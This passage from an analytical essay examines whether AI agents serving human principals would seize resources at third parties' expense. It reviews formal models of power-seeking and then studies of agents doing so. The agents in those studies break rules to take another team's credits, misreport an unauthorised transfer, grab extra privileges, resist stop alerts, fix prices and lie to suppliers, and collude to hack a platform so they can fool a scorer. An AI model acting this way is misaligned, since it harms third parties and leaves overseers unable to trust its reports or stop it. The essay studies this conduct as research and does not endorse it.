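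A principal may need only a faint concern for strangers to spare the village, because people who lose their homes or their lives usually lose far more than anyone gains from the ore. Suppose the principal counts a stranger's loss at some fraction *f* of an equal loss of their own. If digging reduces the villagers' welfare by 100 points and raises the principal's by 2, then *v* is 100*f*, and the principal spares the village once *f* is above 0.02.

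Slight concern for strangers does much less to prevent plain transfers. If the principal gains a pound for every pound a stranger loses, and both value it equally, taking the money is worthwhile for any *f* below 1. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell imagines a "loyal AI" called Robbie that serves only its owner, Harriet. If Harriet cares nothing for others, Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for her. Russell wants such machines to consider everyone's preferences, but with some extra loyalty to their owners so that people will buy them. Hanson replies that any extra weight on Harriet's preferences could still lead Robbie to steal for her.

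The AI may also be unsure what its principal thinks about the village. Russell argues that a robot in this position will generally avoid changing things whose value it does not know. If the AI thinks the village is equally likely to be worth 6 points or nothing to the principal, the average is 3, which is above the threshold of 2, so it would leave the village alone or ask. This helps the neighbours of a principal who is decent but inattentive, but not once the AI has learned that the principal is indifferent.

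The Bit Universe also applies to human principals. A principal might care intensely about a province and want it to be a nature reserve, or want everyone in it to adopt the principal's religion. The AI would then spend resources on the province to change it to 1111. The residents would be safer with a principal who scored the province by how closely it matched what they wanted. If that principal also gave the province more weight than any other region, an optimal AI would leave 0110 unchanged, because nothing it could do with the energy from burning a cell would make up for the loss.

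### How much depends on the assumptions

One reader of *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary of the paper, objected that toy models cannot prove instrumental convergence, though the reader expected it to appear in a wide class of them. The reader wanted to know how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. Tarsney thinks results that rest on such particular assumptions, including discrete regions and set rules for resources, give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. For the village, it matters whether each assumption makes taking resources more or less likely in the model.

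Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in borders. An AI can harm people whose land it never touches, just as factory smoke can drift over a village. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a model without regions. In their model, many features of the world compete under one resource limit, and the AI's goal covers only some of them. They prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every feature left out of its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it slightly and put the freed resources into something that its goal rewards.

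Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had in mind a person who cares about the missing features but failed to mention them. An AI that understands its principal well would not leave them out. But if the principal places no value on the village's drinking water, the water is still missing from the goal, and the same proof applies.

Scoring each region separately also leaves out cases where a principal's enjoyment of one region depends on people in another, which might protect those people. A principal may enjoy a palace only if neighbours admire it, or may want to be richer than others. The value of the palace then depends on the state of the village, and the total is no longer a simple sum. Either preference gives the principal a reason to keep the neighbours alive, but less reason to keep them comfortable.

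The model also assumes that extra resources are never a burden. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, confirm that adding options cannot lower the best result an agent could achieve, provided that gaining the new options uses nothing up and the old ones remain available at the same value. But they point out that real acquisition can take time, change the environment and provoke responses. In the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, only the final state counts, so delay itself does not matter. An AI with a deadline, by contrast, might skip the village because digging would take too long.

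An empty site with better ore would protect the village less reliably. The AI would mine that site first and then, if the factory could still use more, return to the village with more equipment. In response to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundance protects people only if taking their resources as well would use up more than it gained. They found this implausible for the Earth, where sunlight brings roughly 3 kilowatt-hours a day to every square metre of land, but their theorems cannot determine how much the taking would actually use up.

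The most doubtful assumption is that nobody resists. Other people enter the model only as part of how a region responds, and the agent can predict that response perfectly. If the villagers could reduce the agent's gain by *r* units by resisting, it would dig only when *2 − r > v*. Resistance that reduced the gain by more than 2 units would protect them even from an agent that cared nothing for them. Resistance also makes trade more attractive. Suppose the agent could get the same ore without digging up the houses by giving the villagers an extra half unit. It would then prefer trade if it would lose more than half a unit to resistance by seizing the ore.

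Other writers had argued that advanced AI would behave ethically because it gains from cooperating. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this only for an AI that is not much more powerful than all of humanity, since a stronger one could gain more by force. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) supports them for a single encounter, in which an all-powerful AI always steals to avoid paying. If encounters repeat, people can threaten to leave permanently after a theft. An AI that cares enough about future encounters then does better by skimming, that is, taking little enough that people prefer to stay. It still never trades unless someone, such as a government, can compel it to.

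*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats concern for people and losses from conflict as separate quantities. In that model, an AI that places no weight on human welfare gives people resources only in exchange for what they provide. For a human-controlled AI, the corresponding weight is the one its principal places on the welfare of third parties. Third parties can resist more if they have capable AI of their own. Hanson argues that if nearly everyone has a robot like Robbie, the other robots will watch for theft and coordinate to discourage it, so Robbie will be no worse a social problem than a clever human servant.

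Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume an agent that always finds the best strategy, which they say is close to assuming that it knows everything. The result can still hold for a less capable agent. If the agent in the example accepts any strategy within half a point of the best, it is still certain to dig as long as *v* is below 1.5, because leaving the village alone then scores more than half a point below the best strategy.

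Present AI systems behave less consistently than the agent in the formal model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of AI models' error was random variation rather than a consistent tendency in one direction. In all the tasks and frontier models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. This is a reason to doubt that such models could carry out a long industrial plan coherently. But the study covers only failures, and if the AI's principal does not care about the village, digging it up counts as a success.

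A capable AI could also follow a rule other than taking the highest score. Thorstad suggests having it estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's score by that probability or its square. Suppose the village is worth nothing to the principal, and the AI estimates a probability of 0.5 for digging and 1 for leaving the village alone. Multiplying by the probability lowers the score for digging from 3 to 1.5, which is still higher than the score of 1 for leaving the village alone. Multiplying by the square lowers it to 0.75, so the AI leaves the village alone. The estimate depends on whose judgment the AI is predicting, since the villagers would call the digging a catastrophe and the principal might not.

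## From useful to pursued: how strong the convergence claim must be

The region model starts with an agent whose scores are already known. Most of the debate about instrumental convergence asks something harder, which is what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Thorstad thinks that writers on the subject tend to run together three claims of very different strength:

1. Money, power and similar things would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
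2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad calls these Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He is sure that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples now and then, but he would not abandon them for a large sum. So we can't tell what an agent will do just from knowing that money would serve some of its goals, because its other goals may count against the means of getting it.

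How far an agent would go to get resources also matters. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want permanent control over humanity, which most would find unappealing even if they could have it. Proving that AI agents would try to get money therefore doesn't prove that they would disempower anyone to get it.

Gallow also argues that an agent may not pursue something useful if pursuing it has drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would have to give up much less to acquire resources. He replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can estimate the drawbacks for an alien mind without making assumptions about its desires.

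When an AI acts for a human, we know a good deal about what discourages that person from seeking resources. Gallow's own reasons for not seeking a fortune were the time it would take and the chance of failure. A very capable, obedient AI would remove much of both, since its owner would only have to ask. The remaining reasons for restraint would be the ones Thorstad gave for not robbing the bank, and fear of how other people would react. An obedient AI therefore makes people more likely to pursue what is useful to them, without making them any less scrupulous.

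Thorstad's scale runs from drawing a salary to robbing a bank to ruling the world, and people's scruples get stronger at each step. Crowding out fits this scale poorly, because outbidding strangers for electricity may feel as innocent as drawing a salary even if it hurts them more than a robbery would.

### Counting goals in a small decision graph

The best-known mathematical argument that agents would pursue power comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between states, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and always follows a plan that earns the most reward. They ask whether the layout of the states can make some actions best for most possible rewards.

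In their main example, the agent has three doors in front of it and cannot come back once it has gone through one. The left door leads to one place where it can stay for good. The right door leads to two such places. The last door leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. (The original graph has another place on the left, which the agent can visit but not stay in. The count below leaves it out.)

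Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward over a very long time, so only where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final places, and in each, the best door is the one that leads to the 4.

| Door | Places to stay | Arrangements in which this door is best |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 6 of 24 |
| Right | 2 | 12 of 24 |
| Shutdown | 1 | 6 of 24 |

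The proof works by swapping rewards. If the left door is best in an arrangement, swapping the reward of the left-hand place with that of one particular place on the right makes the right door best. Every arrangement that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so the right door is best at least as often. In fact it is best more often, because the 4 is sometimes in the right-hand place that the swap does not use. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the arrangements.

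The general theorem applies when the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, and the agent cannot reach either set in any other way. For any list of rewards, the action with more options is then best in at least as many arrangements of those rewards as the other action.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

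*POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (best total reward starting from s − reward at s)*

The average is over the rewards the agent might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. Subtracting the reward at *s* means the agent gets no credit for where it already is, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If the reward in each place is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Either place on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

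Turner and Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The original theorem guaranteed that avoiding shutdown in this graph was best for at least half of the arrangements, and they raised that guarantee to at least three-quarters. The proportion could be much higher in larger environments. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards would make dying immediately the best choice.

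Seeking power in this sense is not always the best choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second action is best with probability 2/3 when the reward is drawn at random.

A human-controlled AI lets its principal switch it off, so the results about shutdown do not apply. Having more options is still valuable, because a principal with more options can achieve more. But the theorem does not show that keeping one's options open leads to taking what other people have. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others.

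Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown might explain how an AI already trying to disempower humanity could succeed, but not why it would try.

He also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If Dreamland had 96 states where the agent could stay, the best place to stay would be in Dreamland in 96 of every 99 arrangements, or about 97%. If the agent really would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If it would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. The second answer is surely right for people, who don't prefer a building just because it has more identical places to stand.

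Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, the share of arrangements in which he would prefer a crime rises from a half to three-quarters, but he is no more likely to commit one.

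The objection applies directly to a human principal, whose values are not a random rearrangement of anyone's.

Thorstad also expects a superintelligence to have learned enough about morality to prefer helping the old lady. But if the AI is obedient, her safety depends on what its principal has learned about morality.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Tarsney uses a more general framework. His agent faces a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random. He assumes only that the draw treats all outcomes alike, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent prefers at least one outcome to another.

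In this framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one branch of the tree lets the agent do everything another branch does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to take the more powerful branch. If that branch would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, a random agent is almost certain to take it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

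Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to extending an agent's abilities in every direction, though he admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation. Where the idealisation holds, agents with almost any goal would choose more resources and would give up something to get them.

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent would probably choose. His proof compares two ways of influencing a lottery. With four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or give one a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

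| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 | Rule one out |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 | Favour one |

Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which we don't know if we know nothing about their goals.

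Human principals differ in the same way. Someone content with most futures might want an AI to guard against a few terrible ones by storing food and paying for good defences. Someone who cares only about founding the largest company in history might stake everything on one enormous project. Both need resources, but the second probably needs far more that belong to other people. An obedient AI would know which kind of principal it had, and outsiders could often tell as well.

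Convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and in Tarsney's framework no agent can do better than to have it. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so most agents would find it tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or the drawbacks of seeking it were too great. In a world with many powerful parties, seeking power carries great risks and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

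For a human-controlled AI, this means the size of the principal's lead over everyone else matters a great deal. But power in Tarsney's sense includes the power to make other people better off. Near-absolute power would be as useful to a principal who wanted third parties to flourish as to one who wanted their land. Even a reliable prediction that principals will seek such power would leave open how they would treat people while seeking it and what they would do afterwards.

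### What random desires favour

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he finds less convergence. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that it is no more likely to be pleased by one outcome than by another, that its satisfaction is as likely to be above average as below it, and that how much it likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes any other. For any two acts, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

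When Sia has more than two acts to choose from, or faces a series of choices, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. These biases can be mild. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing one of three acts, against 33% and 29% for the others. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology or becoming more intelligent.

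The bias towards later choices comes closest to a bias towards resources. Suppose that each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one the next day. If there are ten prizes, Sia is no more likely to prefer one plan to another, but nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, so it will very probably wait.

Gaining resources may often be a first step shared by many different plans. If nine of the ten things a person might do next year begin with raising money, someone with random desires will probably start by raising money. Whether Gallow's result undermines the usual argument therefore depends on how often plans share this first step, which his framework doesn't determine.

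Gallow warns against equating more choices with more power or safety. In another example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia that settles on a plan at the start will probably play. Killing off humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force more decisions.

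The biases can also conflict, since a path that leaves many later choices is usually less predictable. Gallow wrote in an online reply to critics that he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular case. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. That dispute matters little for an AI under human control, because its principal can redirect it.

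An agent may be biased toward an act and still be unlikely to do it. Gallow says that if asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say 500,000,000. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

Gallow's most doubtful assumption is that liking one world reveals nothing about liking another. But someone who would love a house by the sea would almost certainly love the same house with a different front door. When critics objected to how he spread probabilities over Sia's desires, Gallow asked what distribution they would use instead. That question is hard to answer for an alien mind, but with a human principal, one can start from what people, companies and governments are known to want.

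### When the goals are known

Knowing more about the goals gives reasons to expect both restraint and expansion. People have scruples, as Thorstad's example illustrates, and many of their wants are partly satiable. The online essay *Against Instrumental Convergence* suggests that people's goals explain why some people partly fit the thesis, while everything else they value explains why they have not "tiled the universe with money".

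Many instructions are also too small to require more resources. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop new technology would only delay the delivery. An AI that spent its time on such errands would have little effect on the supply of land or energy, however capable it was.

But companies and states openly seek growth, and their wants do not level off as a person's do. Investors rarely tell a company that it is large enough. Governments promise economic growth to people who are already rich by historical standards, and many want armed forces at least as strong as their neighbours'. Even if every shareholder in a mining company were kind and fairly content, its managers could still be told to earn more than last year.

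Scruples restrain companies and states too, but this restraint depends partly on the people who work for them. An engineer may refuse to approve a dangerous plant, or an official may quietly delay an eviction. If an AI that pursues only the board's goals replaces these employees, the company loses that source of restraint. The board could tell the AI to be as careful as the employees were, but it would have to think of doing so.

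Human control also changes how many agents need to behave badly for serious harm to occur. Thorstad's strongest claim concerns a wide range of agents, because the argument he criticises is supposed to predict the behaviour of AI systems whose goals nobody knows. When humans control the AI systems, a single ruthless principal with a large enough lead could do enormous harm, even if nearly all the others were decent. The average person's scruples are therefore only a rough guide to the risk, especially since the people who control the most capable AI may be unusually ambitious.

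The evidence about human goals strongly suggests that many principals would use AI to pursue more resources, since companies already use human workers this way. It is much weaker evidence that many would pursue resources to the point of catastrophe. Very few companies want to get rid of everyone else, if only because they need customers. They would need customers less if AI could supply everything their owners wanted.

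### Whether one party's gain is another's loss

A principal could gain a lot of power without taking any from third parties. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do, from power to do things, which is the capacity to act in a broad range of ways.

Gaining illegitimate power over other people disempowers them by definition, but gaining the power to do things need not disempower anyone. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients may be able to do more too. Instrumental convergence concerns the power to do things, so an AI's gain in power does not by itself imply that people lose any.

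Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power for themselves and disregard human flourishing. The distinction between the two kinds of power also applies to a human-controlled AI, because it makes no difference to the people affected whether the AI acts for itself or for someone else.

Gaining the power to do things can still hurt others, depending on how one gets it. Bales gives the example of a new mining technology, which could increase the supply of a material and leave everyone with more. But if only a limited stock is easy to reach, whatever one party takes may leave less for others. Similarly, an AI could add to the supply of electricity by building solar farms in an empty desert. If its principal is in a hurry, it is more likely to buy the whole output of an existing dam, which leaves less for the towns downstream.

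People can also lose because of how someone uses power, as when a factory poisons a forest that others depend on, or because they want incompatible things. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all give way if anyone asked for something else. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not defer to each other, as when villagers want to keep their homes and a principal wants the ore underneath.

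How much third parties lose depends heavily on the scope of the principal's goal. Bales contrasts the narrow goal of advising on one stock trade within the next minute with the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Only the second could give a system a reason to take almost everything, as the paperclip maximiser would. That could leave other people unable to get food and shelter or to build decent lives, which Bales calls incapacitation. Crowding out can cause it. He also describes a milder possibility, in which humanity keeps most of the Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. If a human principal controlled those systems, third parties could live well but would have almost no say in the future of civilisation.

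Bales thinks an AI might want power over people mainly to use their labour or to stop them from becoming a threat. Both reasons apply only within a middle range of ability, because a weak AI could not control people and a very strong one would have little to gain from their work or fear from their anger. Within that range, trade might still serve the AI better than force, since even the winner of a war suffers losses.

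The same reasoning applies to a principal with an obedient AI. Once machines can do all the mining, the principal has no reason to force the villagers to work in the mine, but still has a reason to take their land, because the ore is under their houses.

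## What present AI agents do to get resources for their users

According to Premise 2, an AI faithful to its principal has an instrumental reason to get resources. Researchers can now test whether real systems try to do so. They give a task to an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and act over many steps), put somebody else's money or computing power within its reach, and see whether the agent takes it.

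It is harder to work out why an agent took something. There are three main possibilities:

- The user's order called for it.
- The agent misjudged a limit that the user had left unstated.
- The agent was pursuing something of its own. Anthropic gives protecting another model and steering a human co-worker as examples.

An AI under human control can harm third parties because of the orders it is given or because of misjudged limits on what it may do. An agent that pursues its own aims is a separate problem, because it is not under human control.

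Much of the evidence fits none of these neatly. In these cases, an agent tries to finish its user's task by breaking a rule the user stated. A fully obedient AI would not do this, but the cases suggest what agents might do for a user who never made the rule.

Some tests examine only what models write, which makes them less useful here than tests that let the agent act. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced 76 tasks in six categories that probe for reasoning about things like evading shutdown, hacking and deception, and a second model scores the answers. None of the categories is about gaining money or materials. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which applies these tasks to an open model at several stages of its training, cautions that such answers do not establish that a model has a matching internal goal.

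### Taking another team's budget

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as remote assistants on simulated office computers. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to exceed its budget, and the agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to submit a job to a cluster of AI chips before a deadline, and could use a higher-quota account that was not its own. Most of the other shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls.

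Each model did every task three times in each of eight versions, which makes 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the version:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 | 6.7% |
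| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two versions in which the shortcut was permitted are the best evidence for premise 2. The permission was the same in both, but agents took the shortcut much more often when it helped with the task, as one would expect if they wanted the resources as a means of completing it.

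Even so, agents with permission left a useful shortcut alone in more than nine runs out of ten. They had little to gain from it, so this is weak evidence of restraint. The models completed 98.9% of their tasks whenever the official route was open. When it was closed and only the shortcut would work, they broke an explicit rule in more than a sixth of the runs.

The number of cases varied greatly by model and by task. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 cases. The other four, including the one with the AI chips, produced 13 in 960 runs.

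Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also checked what the agents had read and written before acting. They confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69 of the 83, it had opened a document that set out the rule or boundary, although this does not prove that the agent understood it.

The model GLM-5.1, for example, cut the cloud service's costs as far as it safely could and was still 500 credits short. It took the credits from an analytics team, saying that this protected a service commitment and that finance would sort out the transfer later. When GPT-5.5 was blocked in the same way, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 served its user at a third party's expense, as the factory's AI does when it outbids the village, but GLM-5.1 had to break a rule to do so.

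Some agents then misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not think this proves deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. But an owner who relied on the AI's summaries to decide what to veto would not have learned from this description that the transfer was unauthorised.

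In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. A principal who cares about the other team can therefore reduce the risk to it with fairly little effort, at least in a case this simple.

### Taking more than the job requires

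An agent might also gather resources that its task does not need. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models for this by having them maintain a simulated Linux computer. The paper defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, avoiding oversight or resisting termination beyond what the agent's task required. For instance, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also quietly give itself full administrator access.

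The models worked through 2,800 tasks. A judging model flagged power-seeking in 51, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, about 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge also scored resource acquisition separately, and it averaged only 0.87%. Threatening the agents with termination for poor performance did not raise the overall rate.

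Much of what Gemini 2.5 Pro did looks like confusion about how much its user wanted done. It could see the names of later tasks in a queue, so it guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. Azarm and colleagues say its score would have been lower if they had separated out such errors.

To check that their judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. Agents rarely took more than they needed on their own initiative, but this one did so reliably when told to. For an obedient AI, this is arguably the study's most relevant result, though it comes from only one model.

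Another result raises doubts about whether people can control these agents. Midway through their work, the agents received a security alert, with the correct code, telling them to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, usually because it thought they were an attempt to trick it. That caution may be reasonable, but people who cannot reliably stop an AI do not have the control over it that the argument assumes.

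### What agents do when told to make money

In Vending-Bench 2, the AI safety company Andon Labs gives agents a more ambitious goal than office assistants have. Each agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, and that the headline score is an average over five runs. According to TechFeed, the agent starts each run with $500 and is scored on its bank balance at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

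In this game, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reported in February 2026. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so, and it sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

A later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

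In July 2026, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in competition. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed it cut its own price to $2.14, as Reece (2026) relates in a blog post on TechCrunch's account. Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than either rival, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). (That article names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, which is in fact its score from running a business alone.)

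The agents could have done all this without having goals of their own. The test rewarded money in the account, and controlling prices and supplies was a good way to get it. This is instrumental convergence in pursuit of a user's goal. In the simulation, the third parties who lost out were suppliers, rivals and people who wanted a bottle of water.

It is less clear whether the order called for cartels or the agents misjudged what it allowed. Most business owners who ask for profit would not want their company to break competition law. But an agent might reasonably have treated the exercise as a game like Monopoly, in which even kind people try to bankrupt each other. If so, the results are weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

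Opus 4.6 took none of the shortcuts in the office tests, but it fixed prices in the vending business. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in many ways, but it suggests that an AI that behaves well under clear rules may not do so when given an open-ended order to make money, the kind of order the owner of a large company is likely to give.

### People may prefer to leave the order vague

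People may also behave less honestly when a machine acts for them. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could gain by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them and chose a setting for it between accuracy and profit, and only 12 to 16% of this group were honest.

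People who choose "profit" don't have to lie or even ask for a lie. The experimenters also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were much more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced such compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The stakes were small, and someone who misreports a die roll may be horrified by the idea of evicting a family. But the study is evidence about the relationship between a principal and an obedient machine, which most AI safety tests leave out. It suggests that some people give vague orders because they would rather not spell out the harm, and that the machine will often comply where a human employee would balk. An AI that tried to work out what such a principal really meant might not find a wish to treat people fairly.

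### Incidents outside the simulations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

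Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They tried to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and login details. The agents also used computing capacity belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

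The agents that attacked Hugging Face appear to have pursued the score itself, which nobody at OpenAI wanted them to do. OpenAI had not ordered the attack, and agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their tasks, so neither an order nor an unstated limit explains it well. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

This makes the incident weak evidence about human-controlled AI, which by definition would have stopped. But it does show agents trying very hard to get computers and information as a means to an end, and an agent working towards a person's goal might do the same.

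METR's investigation covered only about a week of activity, mostly through some 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text notes any omission important to its conclusions.

In the cases at Anthropic, the models' behaviour was closer to obedience. Some models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later concluded that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents, did not hide what they did, and in some cases tried to stop.

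In this case, the instructions did call for an attack, but only on practice targets. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely, which makes it harder to blame the harm on a factual mistake. Of the findings here, this is the closest to an AI harming a stranger to carry out its instructions.

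Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This is less reassuring when a principal wants Claude to conduct one.

In October 2026, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Like the office agents when the official route was blocked, Claude had worked around a restriction in most of these cases instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

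Judging how common such incidents are also requires knowing how many runs had none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a search through transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its standard protective software, the search found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources, although models did use some faulty settings.

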